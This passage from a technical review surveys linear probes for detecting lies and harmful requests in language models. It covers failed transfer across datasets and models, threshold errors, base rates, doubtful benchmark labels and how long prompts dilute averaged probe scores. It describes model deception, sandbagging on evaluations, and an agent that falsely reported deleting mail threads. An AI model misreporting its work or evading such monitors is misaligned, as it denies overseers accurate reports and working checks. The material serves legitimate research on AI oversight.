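Kumar's transfer tests more directly address a separate question, whether one direction works for several kinds of deception. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.982 on held-out examples from its own dataset. The table shows each probe's results on the other two datasets.

| Training data → test data | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
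| Facts → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Facts → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → facts | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → facts | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

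An AUROC of 0.147 means the probe separates the two groups fairly well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of every score would give an AUROC of 0.853. As with evaluation awareness, an operator would need labelled examples to detect the reversal.

Kumar takes the low mean for the largest model as evidence that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. But unrelated directions would give scores near 0.5, and one pair of datasets scored 0.147 in that model. This pair accounts for almost two-thirds of the fall in the mean between 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter model's score on it is the exception. Measured by distance from 0.5, the probe separates contradicted beliefs better in the largest model than in the 12-billion-parameter one.

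Kumar also tested whether a poor choice of layer caused the failures, by retraining each probe at the best layer for the target dataset. Average transfer fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.663 in the 12-billion-parameter model and from 0.602 to 0.574 in the 27-billion one. The starting averages should match the means of 0.58 and 0.42 in the table above, but they don't. Counting reversed scores as successes would give 0.64 and 0.67, which don't match either. Kumar also tried only one alternative layer per dataset, and the best layer for familiar data may not be the best for transfer.

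*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe's score can reverse while the information stays intact. A model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A final-layer probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations.

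With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are identical, so the training data can't determine which one the probe reads. The two are opposites with a rival, so a probe that follows the answer will rank true and false in reverse. The second probe was trained on more examples, and more varied ones, and it may simply read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu does not claim that the same ambiguity explains failures in other studies.

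In the next experiment, Jayabahu kept Llama-3.1-8B's weights unchanged, varied the system prompt, and trained a new probe for each of 14 versions. The new probes' AUROC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on another version of the prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. In one case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986, although both were perfect on conversations with allies. A large difference in transfer can therefore come from the fitted probe instead of the representation. Kumar had to train a new probe for each model size, so the differences between sizes could partly come from the probes.

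### The same reversal in five smaller models

An independent researcher ran a similar transfer test on three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. The three datasets covered role-played deception, insider trading and sandbagging, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses. Average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but only 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset.

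Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging gave reversed rankings in all five models. AUROC was 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157 in the Llama models, from smallest to largest, and 0.186 and 0.273 in the Gemma models. The reversal doesn't require a large model, and these scores show no consistent trend with size. The difference in format may contribute, since the role-play responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions.

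Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 and the independent researcher got 0.157 for the same transfer on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. Yoo and Skapars read the activations about 47% of the way through the network, and the independent researcher read them at 27.5%. They also scaled the activations differently, so the choice of layer may not account for the whole difference.

A probe's performance also depends on which tokens it uses. In a follow-up on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, training and testing on the average of the last four tokens instead of the whole response raised AUROC from 0.221 to 0.577. The researcher then replaced every sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer. This raised AUROC to 0.428 for the whole-response probe but lowered it to 0.385 for the four-token probe.

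## Whether a probe can be moved from one model to another

The studies of lie probes trained a new probe for each model, but researchers can also try to move a trained probe from one model to another. If this worked, a developer could train a probe on a small model and use it on larger or newer models without collecting activations and training again.

### Why copying the weights fails

Models of different sizes usually have activations of different lengths, so a probe trained on one doesn't fit the other. A probe trained on Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 weights, while each Gemma-2-9B activation has 3,584 numbers. Even if the lengths match, the 500th number in one model need not mean the same as the 500th in another, because training starts from random weights. Two models could represent the same concepts equally well along completely different directions.

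The usual solution is a linear map between the two models' activations. Researchers run the same ordinary texts through both models, A and B, and record a pair of activations, h_A and h_B, for each text. They then look for a matrix F and an offset f that predict B's activation from A's:

h_B ≈ F h_A + f

Ridge regression finds F and f by minimising the total squared error plus a penalty on large entries in F. A second regression with the models exchanged gives a reverse map, h_A ≈ G h_B + g. G is not the inverse of F, and F has no inverse when the two models' activations differ in length. The texts need no labels, and the regression uses no information about the concept the probe detects.

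### One rule for steering vectors and another for probes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved both probes and steering vectors, which need different rules. A steering vector δ is a change in A's activation. Adding it changes the predicted activation of B by

(F(h_A + δ) + f) − (F h_A + f) = Fδ.

The offset cancels, so a steering vector simply moves forward through the map from A to B.

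A probe turns an activation into a score, so B's activation first has to be mapped into A's space. If the probe has weights w, the score there is

w · (G h_B + g) = (Gᵀw) · h_B + w · g,

where Gᵀ, the transpose of G, is G with its rows and columns swapped. A probe with the weights Gᵀw therefore gives the same score directly on B's activations, apart from the constant w · g, which affects the threshold but not AUROC.

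For example, suppose A's activations have two numbers and B's have three. Let G have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0), let g be zero, and let the probe's weights be (1, −1). The new weights are

1 × (1, 0, 1) − 1 × (0, 2, 0) = (1, −2, 1).

The activation (2, 1, 1) in B maps to (2 + 1, 2 × 1) = (3, 2) in A, which the original probe scores as 3 − 2 = 1. The new probe computes the same score directly from the activation in B, as 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

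Moving a probe with the steering rule can ruin the probe. Suppose B's activations match A's except that the first number is ten times larger. The probe rule turns the weights (1, 1) into (0.1, 1), which undoes the change of scale. The steering rule turns them into (10, 1), so the first number counts for 100 times as much as it should. The two rules agree if the map is a pure rotation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried both rules on probes moved into Gemma 3 from two other models. The probe rule kept between 86% and 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, while the steering rule kept at most 17% and in one case scored below chance.

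### What the reverse map leaves out

The regression chooses G to predict A's activations, so a moved probe's score predicts the score that A's own probe would give on the same text. That may be enough for monitoring a property of the text, such as its sentiment or whether it requests something harmful, but it may not be enough for a property of B. If B lies about a fact that A has never learned, A's activations on the same text may contain no sign of a lie. Running A on B's text with A's own probe would be a useful baseline for testing whether B's activations add anything.

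The map also loses some of the information in B's activations. In the numerical example, the activations (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) both map to (3, 2), so every probe moved from A gives them the same score. If the difference between B's first and third numbers encoded whether B was lying, no moved probe could detect it. In general, the weights of moved probes span at most as many dimensions as A's activations have. Chen and colleagues point out the same limit for other features they moved. Probes moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B can't detect differences along at least 1,280 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions.

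If a probe still works after being moved to another model, that is evidence that the two models represent the concept along directions that a linear map can align. This is a more specific similarity than the general resemblance that the convergence hypothesis predicts. But the method cannot find a concept that only the larger model represents, because no probe for it would work in the smaller model.

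### Between sizes of the same family

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that an approximately accurate linear map exists between any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They tested this with steering vectors rather than probes. They used 10 million tokens of general text to fit a map from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one.

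On 13 multiple-choice tasks, the average correlation between the larger model's answers when steered by its own vector and when steered by the moved one ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across tasks. This is limited evidence that the moved vector works, because the same model answers the same questions both times, and its existing preferences would produce a high correlation even if neither vector did anything. The formula for a moved vector also includes the map's offset, even though the offset should cancel. In a more direct test, the moved vector reduced the larger model's refusals of harmful requests about as much as the model's own vector did, though each average used only 15 responses.

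In the same month, Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. Across eight classification datasets, a moved probe was on average about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. A variant that used only a few extracted features did badly on the datasets about code and languages until the researchers retrained the probe. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not test a probe for lying.

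They also tested whether steering vectors that make a model answer in another language still work when moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. For six of the 20 languages, the table gives the share of 163 responses that were in the intended language.

| Language | 2B model, own vector | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, moved vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
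| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |

Vectors for some languages moved almost perfectly and others hardly at all. The map is the likelier cause of the Greek result, because each model's own Greek vector works well, so neither model lacks the concept. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and languages that are more common there tended to move better. Steering vectors for following instructions also moved less well, perhaps because web pages lack the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. A deception probe could have the same problem if the text used to fit the map contains little deception.

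The larger model's own French vector almost never worked, while the moved one usually did. A model's own vector is therefore not always the best available, so comparing a moved vector with it can be misleading.

The map can also come from the models' weights alone. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted one on the vectors that two models use to turn their final activations into scores for each token. Using 100,000 tokens and no text, they could steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. They found little similarity between the token vectors of different Gemma 2 sizes. The successful moves between Gemma 2 models used maps fitted on activations, so a move does not require similar token vectors.

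### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

Bello and colleagues did not establish how large a difference in model size such a map can work across. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a nearly 140-fold difference within the Qwen3 family, using a direction that makes a model check its reasoning less often.

Vitenko made a steering direction using a pair of networks trained on Qwen3-1.7B. One network describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in one maths solution where the model was about to question its own work, and edited each description to predict that the model would carry on instead. The steering direction is the average change in the rebuilt activations. Vitenko then moved it to three larger models and added it at paragraph breaks while they solved 400 maths problems.

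| Model | Tokens saved, 1.7B model's direction | Tokens saved, random direction moved the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.2% | −7.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.1% | −3.5% |

The random direction made answers longer, so the map alone does not explain why the moved direction shortened them. On the models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, the moved direction also shortened answers more than a direction built from the larger model's own activations, which shortened them by about 26%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on these problems and by 3 to 6 points on harder competition problems.

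The savings are close to the original model's 30.2% partly because Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each larger model, choosing the acceptable setting whose saving came closest to the small model's. The result shows that the direction still has its intended effect at 235 billion parameters, but its strength has to be retuned.

The text descriptions transferred much less well. On the small model's own activations, versions rebuilt from the descriptions recovered 63.2% of the variance. For the larger models, Vitenko mapped each activation into the small model's space, described and rebuilt it there, and mapped it back. This recovered 33.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 38.6% for the 30-billion one. Mapping there and back without the text step recovered 58.4% and 68.6%. If the text step kept 63.2% of what the mapping preserved, the totals would be about 37% and 43%.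 The measured figures are only slightly lower, so most of the loss comes from combining two imperfect steps. Vitenko did not test the descriptions on the largest model.

Another test checked whether the descriptions contain anything specific to the larger model. The small model and a larger one read the same text, but at about 964 paragraph breaks they differed in how likely they were to start expressing doubt next. Differences between the descriptions of their activations correlated only weakly with this gap, at 0.07 to 0.19. The descriptions were mostly about the text, as expected if a map from the larger model mainly recovers what the smaller model would have represented.

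### Between model families

All of these studies worked within one model family at a time, so the models shared a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Sadeghi and Becker instead moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used only the activation at the last token of each text, so the different tokenizers were not an obstacle. They fitted the maps on 12,800 passages from Wikipedia and tested two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive.

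Each model's own probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. In all 12 combinations of model pair and concept, the moved probe kept between 81% and 91% of the AUROC above 0.5, which corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.87 to 0.94. These percentages understate the loss, because a fall from 0.96 to 0.87 more than triples the share of wrongly ordered pairs. The moved probes kept 65% to 79% of the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured relative to the spread of the scores.

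Steering vectors moved from one model to another kept between 44% and 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. They did worse than the moved probe in 11 of the 12 combinations, or in nine on the stricter measure of probe performance. Under the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance for calling a concept shared, nine combinations were inconclusive. The 12 results are also not independent, because they come from only three models.

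The maps explained only 13% to 26% of the variance in activations on the test material, the true-or-false answers, compared with 48% to 70% on ordinary text. The truth probes still worked because a probe needs just one direction to be preserved by the map, whereas Vitenko's descriptions depend on much more of the activation.

The models may share a representation of something other than truth. The probes were trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and Sadeghi and Becker tested them on other answers from the same set, so the tests did not include unfamiliar inputs. If true answers in that set have a distinctive style, and all three models represent that style, a probe that detects style would move just as well. A moved probe also has all the faults of the original.

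They also tested probes for a property that depends on the model, namely whether it can answer a question. Moved probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC, even though the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer (0.56 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). This is some evidence that a moved probe can detect more than the content of the text. But in most of the unanswerable cases the model had declined to answer, and obscure questions tend to be difficult for every model, so the probe may be detecting how obscure the question is.

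The evidence on deception is weaker. *Rift* (2026) converts each model's activations into a code of the same length that does not depend on the model's coordinates, so it does not need to fit a map between models. A deception probe trained on one model family then worked on others, but the result weakened when honest and deceptive prompts had equal lengths. Transfer also depended partly on the structure of the prompts.

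Single words are the easiest case because a word has an obvious counterpart in another model's vocabulary, while a concept like deception does not. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 17 language models in 56 cross-family pairings, using vectors that make a model more likely to produce a particular word. In late layers, a vector moved from one model to another by a rotation raised the word's log-probability by 17.6, compared with 17.3 for the receiving model's own vector.

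Most of these methods match each layer to a single layer in the other model, often by relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to choose the layers. They tested it on 42 pairings of seven models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The network predicted each layer of one model from several neighbouring layers of the other, and the match was worse when it was limited to one layer. The layers were in broadly the same order in both models, so relative depth is a reasonable first guess, but it loses information. Sudakov and colleagues also used the layer maps to apply one model's hallucination probe to another model's activations, and report better results than earlier methods on every dataset tested. This is one of the few tests to vary both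 model size and family, but it included no models above 8 billion parameters.

### Reusing a probe on a model's descendants

A probe needs no map if the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one. The two models' activations have the same length, and fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights, so a direction may still mean roughly the same thing in both. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each has a chat version from its developer and a "distilled" version, which DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples produced with its larger reasoning model, R1.

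Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and tested them on types of prompt absent from their training data. The table gives AUROC for the base model's probe, applied unchanged to each descendant, and for a new probe trained on that descendant.

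| Base model | Base | Distilled, base's probe | Distilled, new probe | Chat, base's probe | Chat, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probe did about as well on the descendants as on the base model, with changes between −0.011 and +0.027. Retraining added at most 0.033.

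This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. If only the rotation reduced the probe's performance, and the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, a rotation of θ would leave the probe with cos θ of the original separation between the classes, or about 82% at 35°. On the distilled models, it kept 88% to 98% of the separation. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, where movement doesn't affect its output. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

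This kind of reuse depends on the models sharing a base model. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with hidden harmful behaviour, in which detection directions worked on other models with the same base but not on models with a different one.

The probes partly detect alarming language. A classifier that saw only the text of the prompts had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, their advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. AUROC on OR-Bench barely changed between the base and distilled models, so the extra false alarms probably come from a general rise in scores, which a new threshold could correct.

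Changing the prompts hurt the probes' performance much more than changing the model did. On the base models, AUROC was between 0.09 and 0.24 lower on OR-Bench than on XSTest, whereas switching to a descendant never lowered it by more than 0.015 on either set. With a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench requests, even on the models they were trained on.

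## Whether test scores predict performance in use

A badly placed threshold matters more in use than in a test, because operators have to set it before they see the messages the probe will classify. The behaviour they are looking for is also rare, and nobody knows the right label for most messages. Most tests instead use roughly equal numbers of lies and honest answers, with labels that the researchers assigned.

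### The best-known lie probe and its correction

The Apollo probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in February 2025. They trained a logistic probe on layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using simple facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive.

The tests looked very different. In some, the model played a deceptive character. In another, it acted as a trading bot that had used inside information and had to answer its boss's questions about the trade. In a third kind, it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) later reproduced the results on the role-playing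 test as a check on its own code.

When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match the published recall only by setting the threshold as the released code does, which differs from the method described. The described method averages the token scores within each response, then sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it. The code instead sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the responses. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%, the only corrected figure they give. The other recall figures may also be too high, but the correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

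Short responses are one possible reason that pooling tokens made the threshold too low, even though single tokens usually vary more than averages do. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, with token scores between −1 and 1 that average about 0. The other two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Those ten tokens are about 0.1% of the total, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens is still close to 1. Both short responses exceed that threshold, so the false positive rate is 2% instead of 1%. A threshold based on whole responses would have to be much higher and would miss more lies.

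Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that the threshold was unstable and that even a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly affect recall.

### When lies are rare

Suppose a chat service handles a million messages, of which 100 are lies. If π is the share of messages that are lies, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

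| Recall | False positive rate | Lies flagged | Honest messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1% | 96 | 9,999 | 0.95% |
| 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 9,999 | 0.73% |
| 73.2% | 0.01% | 73 | 100 | 42% |

At a 1% false positive rate, correcting the recall hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. Honest messages outnumber lies by about 10,000 to one, so even a probe that caught every lie would be right in less than 1% of its flags. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more, but the last row is optimistic because it keeps recall the same, when a stricter threshold would also miss more lies.

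A very low false positive rate is also hard to verify. Suppose an operator scores m honest messages and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The threshold's true false positive rate exceeds α only if none of the m messages came from the top-scoring share α of honest messages, which has probability

(1 − α)ᵐ.

To keep this probability below 5%, the operator needs 299 honest messages for a false positive rate of 1% and about 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a more general version of this bound, and considers separately whether the data can certify a threshold and whether any certified threshold still catches enough dishonest messages. The guarantee holds only if the honest messages come from the same distribution as those in use. Ordinary chat messages are weak evidence of how often false alarms will occur in, for example, long coding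 sessions.

A second monitor can check the messages the probe flags. If it catches 90% of the lies among them and flags 1% of the honest messages, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, the flags in the second row of the table would fall to 66 lies and 100 false alarms. About 40% of the final flags would be right, and the second monitor would process only 1% of the traffic. In practice, both monitors may make mistakes on the same messages, which would leave more false alarms.

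The arithmetic is different for an audit, in which researchers ask one model whether it has a hidden goal. Suppose they initially put the probability at 10% and use a probe with a recall of 40% at a false positive rate of 2%, the median performance that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured on trained lies. If the probe flags the model's denial, the probability of a hidden goal rises to 69%, which would justify a closer look. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 6.4%, so the auditors would be only slightly more confident than before that the model has no such goal.

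### What the labels mean

All these calculations assume the test labels are correct. Calling a statement a lie implies something about what the model believes, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They describe several ways an apparent lie may be something else.

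A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice might have learned a reflex response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. They compare this to an opossum playing dead.

The model may also be role-playing. In one prompt from the MASK honesty benchmark, a secret service agent has to reassure the President about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about the agent's posture and expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Role-playing may also be a problem in the insider trading test, whose prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a bot called Alpha.

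A prompt may change what the model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to talk it out of the claim. But after the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief, then its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

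Wrong labels can raise or lower a probe's score. If a test labels honest mistakes as lies, a probe that correctly doesn't flag them loses recall. A probe that detects role-play gains recall when much of the test is role-play labeled as lying, even though it may miss real attempts to deceive.

Researchers define lying by a model in different ways. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the persona the model has adopted, because the user receives the same falsehood either way. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite when it makes it, and they look for that belief in the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues object that labels based on written reasoning count all unwritten deception as honest. A test with such labels can't show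 whether a detector catches deception in general or only deception that the model writes down.

The *AgentDecept* benchmark compares an agent's report with the record of what the agent did and saw, so it doesn't have to determine what the agent believed. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of quota while cleaning up a mailbox and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. Such a report is misleading even if the model believed it, but the benchmark's label doesn't distinguish deceit from carelessness.

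### Testing many kinds of lie

A probe that works on a few scenarios may fail on others. Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench*, released in November 2025, to cover a wider range of scenarios, using four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table describes six of the benchmark's settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* took its examples of lies from the first four.

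| Setting | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Follows an instruction to deceive and gives a wrong answer it would otherwise get right |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | Denies knowing the answer when the user states a harmful aim |
| Harm pressure, choice | Picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions |
| Convincing game | Claims the opposite of its established description of itself |
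| Gender secret | Acts on a trained assumption about the user's gender but denies having one |
| Soft trigger | Does badly on reading questions when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase |

The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier both had balanced accuracies close to 0.5 in many settings. This is much worse than the 2025 results on Llama-3.3-70B suggest, even though that model is one of the four models.

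Doubtful labels may explain part of the failure. In an early version of the harm-pressure data, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised that data. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's responses in the choice setting. It disagreed with the key on 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A wrong key doesn't always make the label wrong, since Llama may have believed the wrong answer. But the higher rate for lies suggests that, in some of them, Llama may have changed its mind about a difficult or badly written question.

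Aletheia's Quest, a competition held in July 2026, used the same definition of a lie. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for versions of three models, and the organisers supplied baseline detectors for comparison. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, published the baselines' results on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The table shows the results for one of the linear probes.

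| Model | Iris: AUROC | Iris: balanced accuracy | Notus: AUROC | Notus: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.950 | 0.635 | 0.617 | 0.507 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.812 | 0.560 | 0.464 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.525 |

On Iris, the Qwen probe ranked lies almost perfectly, but its poorly placed threshold reduced its balanced accuracy to 0.635. On Notus, it was not much better than chance by either measure. The probe for Nemotron, by far the largest of the three models at 120 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Iris.

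After the competition, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a broader collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but gave significantly reversed rankings on at least one. Similarly, each of the eight earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed at least one of three tests designed to separate truth from things that usually accompany it. EleutherAI interprets its results to mean that its probes find real signals of lying, but that the meaning of those signals changes with the context.

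EleutherAI's best detectors relied mainly on a small language model that read the transcripts. The method had a mean AUROC of 0.926 without access to activations, and adding information from inside the model raised this only to 0.945. The final version used a linear probe only for transcripts that involved tools and contained no factual claims to check.

Some of that success came from a shortcut. The group built a set of 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and half always incorrectly, and gave every question the same reply denying any knowledge of the answer. Although only the questions differed, three judge models separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. One judge's own ability to answer the question was an even better predictor, at about 0.82. A probe might use a similar shortcut if the activations reflect how obscure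 a question is.

Comparing a probe with a monitor that reads the same text helps show what the activations add. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that a frozen model computes its activations from the text, so any information they contain about a lie must already be in the text. The activations can, however, make that information much easier to extract.

### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

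Developers can't test a probe on every kind of input it will meet, so they would like success on one unfamiliar dataset to predict success on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this with fine-tuned language models instead of probes. The models had to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The researchers trained models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on one dataset and tested them on seven others.

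Better models tend to do better on everything, so scores on any two test sets look related. To remove this effect, the researchers measured performance repeatedly during fine-tuning. At each point, they used the score on familiar data to predict the score on each unfamiliar test, then subtracted this prediction from the actual score. They checked whether the resulting differences rose and fell together across tests.

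They found no general pattern. The same two tests could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another, and the relationships did not get stronger with model size. Larger models did better on some tests, however. In Meta's OPT models, going from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters raised accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset from 72.7% to 86.8%. On another, PAWS, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

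Probes may behave differently, because they have far fewer weights to fit and don't change the model. But the reversals EleutherAI found suggest that a probe's success on one unfamiliar dataset is also weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

Some researchers have built probes for properties that are easier to label than lying. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. People and language models can label these conversations mostly from the text, without knowing what the monitored model believes.

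They trained their probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six existing datasets that included medical notes, mental health conversations and tool use. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, which is comparable to medium-sized language-model monitors, and used about a millionth of the computation. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model detected 55%.

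High-stakes conversations are probably much more common than lies, which makes false alarms less of a problem. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, 30% of this probe's flags would be correct. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers removed conversations whose stakes GPT-4o labelled ambiguous. The probe also reacted to individual words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

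McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes considerably with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used. With more examples, the probes overtook the best prompted language model. This is a practical advantage over lie detection, where such examples are hard to find and label. They also suggest using probes as a first filter that takes little compute and passes uncertain cases to a language model. People can deliberately evade probes, which is another reason not to rely on one alone.

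### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed public account of probes in a commercial product, and their work informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini. They used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, but users can submit prompts of up to a million tokens. To test the probes on long inputs, they placed harmful requests before, after or between large collections of harmless code. They also built prompts with no harmful request, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

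| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

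The linear probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones, although the model and the kind of request were the same. It missed the long ones because it averages scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose the tokens of a 200-token harmful request score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the average is (200 × 4 − 200) / 400 = 1.5, so a probe with a threshold of 0 catches the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh a few harmful ones.

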